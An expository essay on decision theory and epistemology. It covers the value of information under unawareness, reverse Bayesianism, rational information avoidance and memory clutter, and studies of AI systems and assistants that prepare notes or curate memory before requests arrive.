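The value of an hour of study is roughly the amount an agent learns multiplied by the average value of what it learns. Information gain and learning progress estimate only the amount. If an agent would learn 12 facts from an hour of history and 4 from an hour of chemistry, following learning progress will lead it to choose history. That is the right choice unless the average chemistry fact is more than three times as valuable as the average history fact.

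The favourable tests kept such differences small by spreading need probability evenly over what there was to learn. In Gruaz and colleagues' test, the goal was equally likely to appear in any state, and Gaven and colleagues gave equal weight to each category of goal when measuring success. Results would be much worse in a room with 1,000 learnable lamps and one door. An agent that learned the lamps' patterns one after another would need about 2,000 looks on average to learn the one that opened the door, while an agent that knew which lamp to watch would need four.

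Even a rough forecast helps. If the agent knew that the door's lamp was one of ten, it would need only about 22 looks on average. It could choose the ten using what it knows about future tasks, and use learning progress to avoid wasting time on any that turned out to be random.

Even with a forecast of this kind, learning progress is not a good guide to the value of passwords, telephone numbers or safe combinations. An agent that ignores everything without a pattern will discard them, and one that pursues prediction error will collect them along with every other random string. Either agent needs some sign of what a string is for, such as having seen the safe, to know whether to keep it.

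## What can an agent do about facts and problems it cannot yet describe?

An agent is unaware when its list of possible states, actions or problems leaves some out. For example, an agent that has never heard of safes cannot consider that a string of digits might open one. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count an agent as aware of a possibility if it could take that possibility into account in its decision without gathering evidence or thinking further. By this standard, people can be unaware of something they have overlooked, as well as of something nobody has yet conceived.

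Their main example is a conservationist in Australia who may release a moth to eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She wonders whether the moth will eat the cactus, but it doesn't occur to her that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself.

Suppose the release gains 5 if the moth is harmless to native plants and loses 1,000 if it is not. An ecologist who thinks there is a 1% chance of harm expects to lose about 5 by releasing the moth, so he keeps it caged. A perfect test of the moth's diet would let him release it safely in 99 cases out of 100, so the test is worth 4.95 to him. The standard formula can handle a low probability like his, but the conservationist's probabilities already add up to 1 without the harmful state, so the formula has no term for it. She can't value the test because she hasn't thought to ask whether the moth eats native plants. If she happened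 to see it eating a native shrub, she couldn't use Bayes's rule to update her beliefs, because she had given that observation no probability.

Someone who had considered the danger and given it a probability of zero would also release the moth. Schipper (2025) points out in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* that such a person would bet everything they own that the moth will do no harm. An unaware person has no view about the harm or its absence, and acts as if neither mattered.

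### What it is worth to notice a possibility

In *The value of information and the value of awareness*, Quiggin (2013) defines the value of awareness as the improvement in an agent's expected return from considering all possible states. The value of information is the further gain from learning which state is true.

His example has two equally likely states, which could be a wet season and a dry season on a farm. Planting for only one season earns 100 in that season and nothing in the other. A balanced plan earns b in either season.

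1. A farmer who has thought only of wet seasons plants for them alone and earns 50 on average.
2. A farmer who is aware of both seasons but has no forecast chooses the balanced plan and earns b. The value of awareness is b − 50.
3. A farmer who also has a perfect forecast always plants for the right season and earns 100. The value of information is 100 − b.

The two values add up to 50 whatever b is.

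| What the farm can grow | Balanced income | Value of awareness | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate wet and dry crops that compete for land | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Crops that partly suit both seasons | 70 | 20 | 30 |
| Crops that do almost equally well in both | close to 100 | close to 50 | close to 0 |

Awareness of a neglected state is most valuable when an agent can prepare for that state without giving up much. If the farmer can prepare for dry seasons only by giving up wet-season crops, learning that dry seasons can occur is useless without a forecast.

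When there are more states, Quiggin assumes that the unaware agent has thought of only one, and that the chance of its having thought of a given state equals that state's probability, p. If m is the most the agent could earn in that state, the unaware agent earns Σ p²m on average and the fully informed agent earns Σ pm. The two values therefore add up to the difference, Σ p(1 − p)m. In the version published in 2016, Quiggin describes this total as independent of the available choices "except for scale effects".

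The result depends on what an unaware agent does about the states it has missed. The farmer in step 1 doesn't plan for dry seasons. Quiggin also considers an agent that doesn't distinguish the two states and looks only at plans that pay the same in both. A farmer like that would choose the balanced plan anyway, so awareness would be worth nothing, but a forecast would still be worth 100 − b.

Only someone who already knows about both seasons can do these calculations. To calculate the value of knowing about dry seasons, the unaware farmer would have to think of them, and would then be aware of them. An adviser can use the value of awareness to decide what to mention, and an agent can use it when reviewing its past mistakes, but an agent can't use it to decide which unknown possibility to look for.

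### When free information misleads

Galanis (2015), in *The value of information under unawareness*, showed that information can have negative value for an unaware agent. The agent in his model has correct probabilities for the events it is aware of, and it understands its actions and payoffs. But what it is aware of varies with the state, so its awareness is evidence about the state, which the agent misreads.

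An art dealer could make this mistake. He would gain 10 by buying a painting if it is genuine and lose 10 if it is forged. He knows 40% of such paintings are genuine, so he expects to lose 2 and doesn't buy. The seller then offers him a free report that mentions only the tests the painting has passed. The dealer has never thought of testing canvas or paint, but once he reads about a test, he knows how many paintings pass it.

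| Painting | Chance | What the report mentions | Dealer's probability that it is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.4 | Old canvas and old paint | 1 |
| Forged on new canvas | 0.3 | Old paint | 0.57 |
| Forged with new paint | 0.3 | Old canvas | 0.57 |

If the report mentions only the canvas, the dealer reasons that 70% of paintings have old canvas and 40% are genuine, so the chance that this one is genuine is 0.4/0.7, or 57%, and he buys it. The absence of the paint test from the report proves that the painting is a forgery, but he can't notice this because he has never thought of that test. He buys every painting and loses 2 on average, so the free report has a value of −2. A dealer who knew about both tests would buy only the genuine paintings, and the report would be worth 4 to him.

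Galanis traces the harm to an asymmetry in what the agent learns from its own awareness. The dealer learns from the tests a report mentions but not from the ones it leaves out. This violates an assumption behind Good's theorem, that the possible results exclude one another. The dealer takes the two short reports to mean "old canvas" and "old paint", and both can be true of a genuine painting.

### Revising probabilities when the list grows

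When an agent discovers a new possibility, it has to make room for it among its existing probabilities. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this in *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013). Bayes's rule removes the states that the evidence has ruled out and keeps the ratios between the rest. The reverse rule adds states and keeps the ratios between the old ones:

P_new(A) / P_new(B) = P_old(A) / P_old(B)

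For example, the workshop assigned probability 0.3 to its part being faulty and 0.7 to its being sound. It now realizes that the part may have been made for a different machine. If it gives this a probability of 0.1, the other two fall to 0.27 and 0.63, which are still in the ratio 3 to 7. An agent that follows the rule can keep its old ranking of any two actions that are equally good in the new state. But the rule doesn't determine the new state's probability.

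Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule fails whenever the new possibility is evidence about the old ones. In one of their examples, you see your partner, who claimed to be working late, enter your best friend's house. You conclude that the two are having an affair and aren't just close friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning your birthday party. This should make an affair less likely relative to a close friendship, but the rule would keep the ratio of the two probabilities fixed.

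The philosopher Anna Mahtani gives a simpler case, which Steele and Stefánsson also discuss. You think a fair coin has a lion on its tails side, so you give "heads" and "lion" a probability of 0.5 each. You then learn that some coins of this kind show Stonehenge instead. If you think one in ten does, your probability for "lion" should fall to 0.45, while your probability for "heads" stays at 0.5.

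A defender of the rule could reply that in these examples the agent takes two steps. It first adds the new possibility and keeps the old ratios, then revises those ratios as it would after any other evidence. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing prompts the second step, since the agent has observed nothing new. The reply also makes the rule much less useful, because the agent's final probabilities could then have any ratio. A defender could also reply that "affair" expresses a different claim once a party is on the list, but Steele and Stefánsson call this ad hoc.

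Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule may be defensible in Karni and Vierø's narrower setting, and that it can hold when a discovery favours neither of two old claims over the other. The agent must judge for itself whether a discovery is neutral in this way. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) have since generalized the rule to cover discoveries that eliminate states the agent had thought possible.

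Even slight doubt about the original probabilities can make an agent appear to break the rule. In a version of Schipper's example, an agent has 90% confidence in a prior that gives a claim a probability of 1/2, and 10% in a prior that gives it 2/3. It acts on whichever prior it trusts most. When it becomes aware of a new question, it thinks of ten ways to extend the first prior and divides the 90% equally among them, so each gets 9%. It thinks of only one way to extend the second, which keeps its 10%. The agent therefore switches to the second prior, and the probability it acts on rises from 1/2 to 2/3, even though each extension follows the rule.

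### Leaving room for "something else"

An agent that has met surprises before can expect more of them. In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2014) let an agent add the outcome "none of the above" to its list and assign it a probability and a utility. In their example, a patient chooses between an established medicine and a new one that did better in trials. Each may succeed, fail or have some effect that nobody has imagined. The patient may think only the new medicine could have such an effect.

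Suppose success is worth 100 and failure 0. The old medicine succeeds 70% of the time. The new one succeeds 80% of the time, fails 15% of the time and does something else 5% of the time. If u is the utility of "something else", the new medicine is worth 80 + 0.05u, so the patient should prefer the old one only if u is below −200. If a patient would rather bet on the new medicine succeeding than on the old one succeeding, but still takes the old one, an observer could infer that the patient is probably worried about an outcome other than success or failure.

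The agent can now use the standard formula to value a search for something it can't describe. If u is −300, the new medicine is worth 65, so the patient takes the old one, which is worth 70. A long trial could show in advance whether the new medicine would have an unforeseen effect. The patient would then take the old medicine in the 5% of cases where it would, and the new one otherwise. The expected payoff with the trial is 0.05 × 70 + 80 = 83.5, so the trial is worth 83.5 − 70 = 13.5.

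This figure assumes that every unforeseen effect is equally bad. Suppose instead that half are as good as a success and half are worth −700. The average is still −300, but a trial that identified the effect would be worth 14.25, because the patient could accept the harmless ones.

Unknown problems are harder to account for than unknown outcomes. An agent can assign a 10% chance to its next task being one it has never imagined, but it still won't know which signals would help with that task. Blackwell's ranking can still help if the task's payoffs depend only on states the agent has already listed, because the ranking holds for every decision problem over those states, including problems nobody has described.

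Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can form a clear idea of all the possibilities they have missed. They prefer an entry that covers only what the agent suspects it may have left out. They note that an agent with no such suspicion has no such entry, so the method can't help the conservationist until she begins to doubt her list. The philosopher Chloé de Canson, whom they cite, argues that a rational agent would always leave some probability for what it has missed.

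An agent that expects to become more aware can also check whether it should trust the change. Steele and Stefánsson argue that, if nothing else will affect its judgement, its present probability for a claim should equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. Someone who gives sunshine a probability of 0.4 can reasonably expect to move to 0.6 or 0.2 with equal chances. They should not expect to move to 0.6 for certain, because if they know their probability will rise, they should already have raised it.

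This is the condition of trust under which Skyrms extended Good's theorem. The art dealer fails it because his probability that a painting is genuine is 40% before the report and at least 57% after any report he could receive. If he noticed that every report made him more eager to buy, he would have reason to distrust the reports, even without knowing which tests he was missing.

### Counting past surprises

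An agent can use its record of past surprises to estimate the probability of "something else" in the calculation for the new medicine. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that an agent should expect to have missed something when its situation is as new or complex as earlier ones in which it missed something. They apply this to solar geoengineering, a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policy-maker might prefer to go ahead in every state of the world on their list, yet decide against it because the unforeseen effects of major technologies have tended to be bad.

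Karni and Vierø interpret the utility of "none of the above" as an attitude to the unknown, such as fear or excitement. Steele and Stefánsson think this utility should rest largely on the same kind of evidence as any other estimate. Steele and Stefánsson's interpretation is more useful for an agent valuing a search, because the patient's trial is worth 13.5 only if −300 is a reasonable estimate of the harm.

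Counting past surprises can overstate how many are still to come. Suppose a clinic has recorded 100 side effects of 20 different kinds. Each kind was new once, so 20% of the records were surprises, but most of those probably came early. A better estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 based on an idea of Alan Turing's, is the share of records that belong to kinds seen exactly once. If there are four such records, the chance that the next side effect will be of a new kind is about 4%, because each of those four would have been a surprise if it had come last.

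The method assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, which may not be true of the first large-scale use of a technology. Discoveries can also change how much there is left to find. Karni and Vierø observe that explorers who mapped new regions of the Earth left fewer to discover, whereas the discovery of the structure of DNA opened up new questions and suggested that people had been more ignorant than they thought. In their model, the probability of "none of the above" can rise, fall or stay the same after a discovery, and the agent decides which.

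A count of surprises also doesn't show how much the next one will matter. Like the caretaker's log, it may leave out the rare case that matters most.

### Does unawareness undermine learning as well as acting?

An agent that can't foresee the effects of its actions can try to learn more before acting. Writers on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, disagree about whether this works. Their dispute is about people who want to do the most good for everyone, including those in the distant future. Some argue that such people are "clueless", meaning that they have no justified way to rank their options by total consequences.

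Anthony DiGiovanni argues that efforts to learn have the same problem. In a passage quoted in *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, he imagines someone who spends free time thinking about which projects would hold up despite what they are unaware of. Doing so may make certain strategies stand out to them later, and they may then attempt something worse than they otherwise would have. He thinks it is a mistake to give intended consequences more weight than unintended ones, since either could have large effects on the future.

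The post replies that imaginable cases where learning goes wrong don't show that it is a bad policy in general. People may not carry out their present intentions perfectly later, but they may come close enough to justify a decision to learn. The post also asks why altruism should differ from other fields, in which learning seems to work. It says it would be especially strange if people had no reason to prefer trying to end their cluelessness to doing something random. But it concedes that knowledge is never really free, and that some people who represent their beliefs by ranges of probabilities would even pay to avoid free knowledge.

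Whether an agent should try to learn more depends largely on how narrow a range it can justify for the side effects of learning. Suppose a year of study would improve an agent's later choices by 5 on average. If the side effects are worth between −2 and 2, the total is at least 3 and the agent should study. If the agent can only justify a range of −20 to 20, the total is between −15 and 25, and the agent can't tell whether studying is worthwhile. DiGiovanni only has to show that nobody can justify the narrower range, not that learning does harm.

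Altruism might be different because an impartial altruist has to count effects on everyone, however distant, and has no record of how earlier studies turned out on that scale. A workshop that studies its machines counts only its own costs, which leaves out most of the study's side effects, and it can soon check whether the study was worthwhile. Success in other fields is therefore weak evidence that the range is narrow. It is stronger evidence for intermediate goals, such as forecasting more accurately or noticing omissions sooner, because people can check their progress on these. But even much better forecasts are worth nothing to an altruist whose choice they could never change.

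## When is an agent better off not learning or not storing a fact?

According to Good's theorem, free evidence never lowers an agent's expected payoff. The art dealer was an exception because he was unaware of some tests, but an agent with a complete list of possibilities can also have good reason to decline evidence. Evidence is also rarely free, since learning takes time and a memory full of useless facts is slow to search.

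### An agent that may misread the evidence

Good's proof assumes the agent is certain that it will update by Bayes's rule. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* drops this assumption. In its first example, someone will toss a fair coin twice, and Ann can bet on the second toss. A bet on either side wins 1 or loses 2, so she would rather not bet. She can watch the first toss for free. She knows the tosses are independent, but thinks she has a probability ε of committing the gambler's fallacy and becoming 90% confident that the second toss will differ from the first. If she did, she would make a bet that she now values at 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5. Watching is therefore worth −ε/2, or −0.05 if ε is 10%.

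The first toss was no use to Ann, but even useful evidence can do harm. Suppose the coin has an unknown bias, so that whichever side lands up on the first toss has a 2/3 chance of landing up on the second. Ann can bet 1 at even odds or make a wild bet that wins 2 or loses 10. If she doesn't watch the first toss, her best expected gain is 0.

1. If she updates correctly, she makes the even bet on the side she saw, which is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.
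2. If she overreacts and becomes 95% confident, she will value the wild bet at 1.4 and the even bet at 0.9, so she makes the wild one. By her present probabilities it is worth 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 10 = −2.
3. If she overreacts with probability ε, watching is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε. She should look away if ε is above 1/7.

Ann may in fact always update correctly. She has reason to look away as long as she thinks a mistake is likely enough. To allow for mistakes, Neth changes the first term of the standard formula so that it covers the actions the agent expects to choose, whether or not they are the best ones:

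Value of a signal = Σₛ P(s) Σₐ P(agent chooses a | s) Σₓ P(x | s) u(a, x) − maxₐ Σₓ P(x) u(a, x)

Neth proved two results for agents whose updating mistakes are unrelated to which action is best. First, an agent's doubt that it will update correctly never makes evidence more valuable. Second, any such doubt, however slight, makes some evidence harmful in some decision problem. Such a problem can be constructed by offering the agent a bet that looks good only at the mistaken probability.

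Bounded agents have the most reason to doubt that they will update correctly, because exact updating may take more computation than they can do. Neth adds that any physical agent, including an AI system, can malfunction. In one of his everyday examples, a patient whose blood marker has risen within the normal range may see a trend in a random fluctuation and ask for needless tests. In another, a teacher who grades essays without seeing the names can't give too much weight to a student's earlier marks.

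### When looking is itself evidence

*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, by Schwarz, gives an example in which an agent chooses between a black box and a white one. A reliable predictor put $1 in the black box if she expected the agent to look out of the window first, and $2 in the white box if she didn't. The agent thinks the two predictions equally likely. If it doesn't look, it will take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If it looks, it will conclude that she probably expected it to, and take the black box. By the agent's present probabilities, the black box is worth only $0.50, so it should not look. The weather outside is irrelevant to the choice. Good's proof assumes that an agent learns only the result of its observation, but this agent also learns that it looked.

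In another of Schwarz's cases, a psychologist puts $1 in whichever box she thinks the agent would choose without evidence. Someone then offers the agent a note that has a 90% chance of naming the right box. The agent is sure of $1 if it doesn't read the note, because the money is already in the box it would choose. If it reads the note, it will follow it, and then expects only $0.90.

Both cases assume causal decision theory, in which an agent considers only what its actions would bring about. In evidential decision theory, an agent also treats its action as evidence about the state. The two theories differ on Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. Skyrms points out that an evidential agent would refuse a free look inside the opaque box. If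 the predictor is right nine times in ten, evidential reasoning values taking only the opaque box unseen at $900,000. An agent that looks will take both boxes whatever it sees, so it should expect 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $101,000. Skyrms argued that Good's theorem still holds in causal decision theory, but Schwarz's two cases involving boxes count against this.

Some knowledge changes the payoffs directly, as when learning who the murderer is spoils a crime novel. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, reply that such evidence isn't free in Good's sense, because it reduces the reader's enjoyment.

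A law can have a similar effect. *Information Avoidance and Overvaluation in Sequential Decision Making under Epistemic Constraints* (Li and Pozzi, 2021) considers owners who must make a costly repair once the probability of failure passes a legal limit, and who must share what they learn with the regulator. Suppose the limit for the workshop's part is 0.32. An alarm from the poorer test, which was worth nothing without the limit, raises the probability of a fault from 0.30 to 0.34. The workshop would then have to spend 40 to avoid an average loss of 34. Alarms come 53% of the time, so the workshop would pay up to 3.2 to avoid the free test.

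### A glance at an unmarked clock

Good also assumed that the agent can tell which result it has seen. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with a single hand and 60 unmarked positions. A glance shows the hand's position only to within one place. For 60 cents the agent can buy a bet that pays $1 if the position is odd, or a similar bet on even. Without looking, it should buy neither. If the hand is at 52, a glance narrows the position to 51, 52 or 53, two of which are odd, so the agent bets on odd and loses. The same happens at every other position, so an agent that looks always loses 60 cents.

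To pick the middle of the three positions, the agent would have to know exactly which three the glance had left open, and Ahmed and Salow think a blurred view may not tell it that. They accept that looking does no harm if the agent ends up confident enough in the middle position. But at suitable prices for the bets, the problem remains as long as each neighbouring position gets a probability above 25%.

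They replace Good's advice with a weaker principle, that an agent should make its action depend on the answer to a question whenever it can do so for free. The agent doesn't need to learn the answer. For example, a bettor could program a computer to choose the bet according to what metal a coin contains, without finding out the metal. The clock is no exception to this principle, because glancing at it doesn't make the bet depend on the hand's position in the way the agent would choose beforehand.

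### Agents that do not maximize expected payoff

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory for agents who care about risk as well as averages. Such an agent starts with an option's worst payoff and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of getting at least that much. A cautious agent might square that chance. Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* uses the squaring function to compare two lotteries over three states.

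| | State 1 (chance 1/6) | State 2 (chance 1/3) | State 3 (chance 1/2) | Value now | Value if state 3 is ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild lottery | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| Bold lottery | −1 | 4 | 0 | 0.14 | 1.22 |

The agent now prefers the mild lottery. Suppose a free test would show whether state 3 holds. If it does, both lotteries pay 0. If it doesn't, the agent will switch to the bold lottery. Running the test therefore amounts to choosing the bold lottery from the start, which the agent values half as much as the mild one. (An agent that maximized expected payoff would choose the bold lottery with or without the test, so the test would be worth nothing to it.) Buchak argues in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) that seeking more evidence is not rational when the possible gains do not make up for the risk of being misled. Campbell-Moore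 and Salow (2019) argue that if this kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even for someone who cares only about accurate beliefs.

Agents that hold ranges of probabilities can have a different reason to avoid learning a fact. In Bradley and Steele's example, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A coin toss selects an urn, and the agent can bet on a marble drawn from it, winning 3 if it is black and losing 1 if it is white. The chance of black is 0.5, so the bet has an expected value of 1. If the agent learns which urn was selected, its probability for black spreads to the whole range from 0 to 1, and the bet's expected value to a range from −1 to 3. An agent that judges options by their worst expected value will then refuse the bet and get nothing, so it would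 pay up to 1 not to learn which urn was selected.

Many philosophers and economists think such results count against the theories and not against evidence, because a good theory of choice should never make an agent pay to stay ignorant. Neth answers that expected-payoff maximizers like Ann must sometimes refuse free evidence too. That weakens the argument, but the cases still differ. Ann refuses because she may make a mistake, whereas Buchak's agent refuses even though it expects to follow its theory perfectly. Buchak maintains in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that such agents are rational. Ahmed and Salow add that evidence which doesn't settle a question can move a belief away from the truth, so someone who dislikes risk need not always welcome free evidence.

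For an agent that uses a range of probabilities, Bradley and Steele suggest a compromise: the agent rules out an option only when another does better at every probability in the range. It is then always allowed to accept free evidence, though it may also refuse it. Ye proposes that the agent choose a plan before seeing the evidence and then keep to it. An agent certain to follow the plan that looked best beforehand never does worse with more evidence, because it can still plan to ignore what it sees. The cautious agent, for example, could run the test and take the mild lottery whatever the result.

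### The costs of attention and clutter

All these cases assume that gathering and remembering evidence takes no time or energy. In practice, as Campbell-Moore and Salow note, gathering and processing evidence almost always takes both. Skyrms imagines an agent that always has more free evidence available and can always postpone its decision. Such an agent would never act if it insisted on gathering all the evidence first.

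Storing a fact also makes others harder to find. Suppose an agent searches its memory item by item in no particular order, and each check lowers its utility by 0.001. One extra item adds half a check to the average successful search. Over 10,000 searches, this lowers utility by 5, which is more than many facts are worth. Searching a sorted memory takes far fewer checks, because each check can rule out half of the remaining items. If a sorted memory already holds 1,000 items, one more adds about 0.0014 checks to each search, which lowers utility by about 0.014 over 10,000 searches.

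The philosopher Gilbert Harman proposed in *Change in View* (1986) that people should not fill their minds with trivialities, a principle he called clutter avoidance. He was opposing the idea that people should believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Someone who believes that it is raining could infer endlessly many conclusions that are not worth the effort of drawing, such as "it is raining or the moon is hollow" and "it is raining or the sea is dry."

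Jane Friedman developed the idea in *Junk Beliefs and Interest-Driven Epistemology* (2018). She calls a subject junk for a person at a given time if it is of no use or interest to them then. If people should avoid junk beliefs, good evidence for a claim is not always enough to make believing it right, and what people should believe depends partly on what they care about. Other philosophers find this too radical and deny that clutter avoidance is a rule about belief. A bounded agent needs a rule about storage whichever side is right, but it can't simply discard whatever is junk now, because it may need some of it later.

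### A rule for storage

An agent can compare the expected benefit of a fact with the costs of keeping it and finding it again. It should keep the fact if

r × B > K + r × F

Here r is the probability that the agent will need the fact, B is how much the fact helps when needed, K is how much keeping it hurts, including by slowing searches for everything else, and F is the effort of finding it in memory when needed.

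A fact that is easy to look up is rarely worth memorizing. For the agent with the safe and a deadline, the first twenty digits of the combination are worth 10. If storing them for a year costs 0.05 and retrieving them from memory costs 1, they are worth keeping when r is above 0.56%. But if someone at the safe will sell the same digits for 2, remembering them saves only 2, and r must be above 5%.

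Discarding a fact may be irreversible, while an agent that keeps it can still discard it later. Suppose r is only 0.2%, so the digits are not worth keeping for a year. In a month, however, the agent will learn whether it is going to work with safes. There is a 1% chance that it is, in which case r rises to 20%. Otherwise r falls to zero. Keeping the digits for the first month costs 0.004, and the chance to keep them longer if the agent will work with safes is worth about 0.018, so the agent should keep them until it finds out.

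### Which objections apply to facts of unknown use

Schwarz's agent has a reason not to look out of the window only if it knows how the predictor filled the boxes. The workshop likewise has to know the legal limit before it has a reason to avoid the test. An agent that doesn't know how it will use a fact can't tell whether it will face a situation like these, and it might equally meet a predictor who rewards looking. The clock, lottery and urn cases also depend on particular bets, so they give an agent no general reason to avoid facts whose use is unknown.

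Every fact takes resources to keep and find, and every fact can be misread. Misreading matters most for facts the agent will rarely need, because it can misuse them in all the decisions where they should make no difference. Suppose the workshop can run its sensitive test for free before it knows the replacement cost. If the cost is 40, the test is worth 10.6. If the cost is 80, the workshop should ignore an alarm, but there is a 20% chance that it will panic and replace the part. Panicking after every alarm would cost it 5.8 on average, so a 20% chance of panicking costs it 1.2. If the two replacement costs are equally likely, the test is still worth 4.7. But if the chance of the lower cost is under about 10%, the workshop does better without the test, unless it can commit in advance to replacing the part after an alarm only if that costs less than 66.

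## How well do AI systems and research funders foresee what will be useful?

The rule for storing a fact depends on forecasting how likely the agent is to need it and how much it will then help. Researchers can test how well an AI system makes such forecasts by having it prepare before they reveal the task, then measuring how much the preparation helped. Research funders can rarely run such experiments, so the evidence on their foresight comes mostly from records of what funded projects led to.

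### Thinking about a text before the question arrives

A language model usually starts work when a user sends a request, but it often already has the relevant material, such as a document or a program's code. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could use the idle time before the request.

1. The model receives a text with no question. Its instructions tell it to draw inferences that might help later, and it can rewrite its notes up to ten times.
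2. The question arrives.
3. The model answers using its notes, with a limited budget of tokens.

For comparison, the same models also received the text and the question together and did all their reasoning then.

Lin and colleagues made their tasks by splitting existing mathematics problems into a text and a final question. They used 7,500 school-level word problems and 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American competition. One text lists a collection of toys, which a new tube of bouncy balls brings to a total of 320. If a model has already added up the other toys and got 271, it needs only one subtraction when it is then asked how many balls were in the tube.

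On both sets of problems, models that had prepared before the question arrived needed only about a fifth as many tokens afterward to reach the same accuracy. One of the six models, o1, gained little. Extra preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on the school problems and 18% on the competition problems, though five parallel sets of notes generally worked better than ten.

The fivefold saving leaves out the cost of preparation. To include it, Lin and colleagues treated tokens produced after the question as ten times as expensive as those produced before it, because fast responses cost more to provide. When ten questions shared a text, preparation cut the average cost per question by a factor of up to 2.5. Preparation was less worthwhile when fewer questions shared a text.

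Whether preparing notes in advance saves money depends heavily on how the price of tokens used later, to answer questions, compares with the price of tokens used for preparation. Suppose preparing notes takes 5,000 tokens and shortens each answer from 250 tokens to 50. If later tokens cost ten times as much, each question saves the equivalent of 2,000 preparation tokens, so preparation saves money overall by the third question. If all tokens cost the same, it only breaks even at the twenty-fifth.

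### Predictable questions and distracting notes

Lin and colleagues measured how predictable each question was by calculating the probability that another language model, Llama 2, assigned to the question's wording given the text. They then sorted the school problems into five groups by predictability. The accuracy advantage of preparation over ordinary reasoning grew as the questions became more predictable.

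One of the most predictable questions was how many grapes the owner of a field could harvest in two years, which followed a text about the field's yield. One of the least predictable followed a text about two people walking to a shop, and included the new detail that they had already wasted 48 minutes getting coffee, which could not be inferred from the text. But the predictable questions were also much simpler, so differences in difficulty may partly explain the pattern.

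Preparing notes helped the models even when they didn't guess the exact question. In Lin and colleagues' tests, models that prepared notes and then saw the real question did far better than models that had to guess the question from the text and answer their guess.

When the model could use many tokens after the question, preparation stopped helping, and ordinary reasoning did slightly better on the school problems. Lin and colleagues suggest that the notes distracted the model with irrelevant inferences. They saw the same reversal when they tested an agent on 33 feature requests for two open-source programs, scoring it on whether it edited the same files as the human developers. Studying related changes beforehand reduced later token use by up to a third at low budgets, but the unprepared agent did better at high budgets, perhaps because the prepared one edited too many files.

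These tests probably make preparation look more useful than it would be in practice. Nearly every sentence of a mathematics problem is relevant to its question, whereas a long report contains many details that nobody will ask about. In the programming test, the researchers had also picked out the related changes, so the agent didn't have to judge which parts of the program's history would matter.

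### Assistants that prepare between requests

An assistant that works for someone over many conversations has to forecast a wider range of needs. The assistant in *Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) lists the user's likely next needs whenever it is idle. It discards those it considers improbable and scores each remaining need on its relevance to the user, its timeliness, how much the assistant has yet to learn about it, and how much preparing for it would add to the assistant's memory. If a need's weighted average score is high enough, the assistant searches for evidence and stores what it finds.

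In 200 scenarios invented by Hu and colleagues, an assistant that tried to anticipate users' needs took 6.9 turns of conversation on average to meet them all, compared with 8.1 for one that waited for requests. It also made 28% fewer unsupported statements. But the researchers designed the scenarios so that some needs followed predictably from earlier ones, and a program played the user. The result shows that an assistant can find predictable needs when they exist, but not how common such needs are in real conversations.

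*Context Recycling for Long-Horizon LLM Inference* (Thomas, 2026) describes a system that forecasts from past use, in line with Anderson and Schooler's work on memory. Every night it reruns the previous day's 50 most common database queries and calculates other figures that people are likely to want. Thomas reports that it had a stored answer for about 20% of questions in the first week, 70% by the fourth and over 90% from the twelfth. These figures are approximate and come from Thomas's own system. They cover only the questions people asked, so they do not show how many prepared answers went unused. They also do not show whether the questions without a stored answer were the important ones.

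### What an AI agent should remember

Designers of agent memory have begun to forecast usefulness explicitly. *Beyond Heuristics* (2025) proposes scoring each addition or deletion by its long-term effects, including its effect on how useful later memory searches will be. In *Situated Memory for Future Agent Decisions* (2026), the part of the agent that writes to memory predicts follow-up tasks and compares how much harm omitting different details would do. For example, an agent carrying out a current arrangement needs its code, but a later audit may need the reference for an arrangement that has lapsed.

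In *Leto*, Chen and Paracha (2026) present a memory system that keeps every conversation, so it mostly avoids having to predict what will be useful at the time of storage. They argue that an unnecessary detail only takes up storage space, while a missing one harms every later request that depends on it. The system instead predicts usefulness when it chooses which memories to show the agent. If a user asks for a hotel, a search for similar text may miss an old remark that the user is in a wheelchair, so Leto also keeps a short profile of lasting facts about the user and shows it in every conversation.

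For other memories, Leto starts with a forecast u₀ between 0 and 1 and revises it each time the agent sees the memory. A good outcome, such as the user confirming the information, counts as 1, and a bad one, such as a correction, counts as 0. After n outcomes, with the original forecast counting for as much as k of them:

Usefulness score = (k × u₀ + number of good outcomes) / (k + n)

This is a compromise like the caretaker's average of a broad and a narrow record. With u₀ = 0.4 and k = 2, three good outcomes in a row raise the score to 0.76. Leto shows a memory found by search only if the memory's score reaches a threshold. As with the caretaker, a useful memory may therefore never be shown if its first forecast is too low.

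Chen and Paracha tested whether agents followed preferences that users had mentioned earlier. With the memory system Leto, the agent did so in 60.5% of cases, compared with 44.2% for the best of six other memory systems. An agent given the entire conversation did so in only 3.3% of cases, so keeping a fact does not ensure that an agent will use it. Even when Leto showed the agent a preference, as judged by a rough count of matching words, the agent followed it only 64% of the time.

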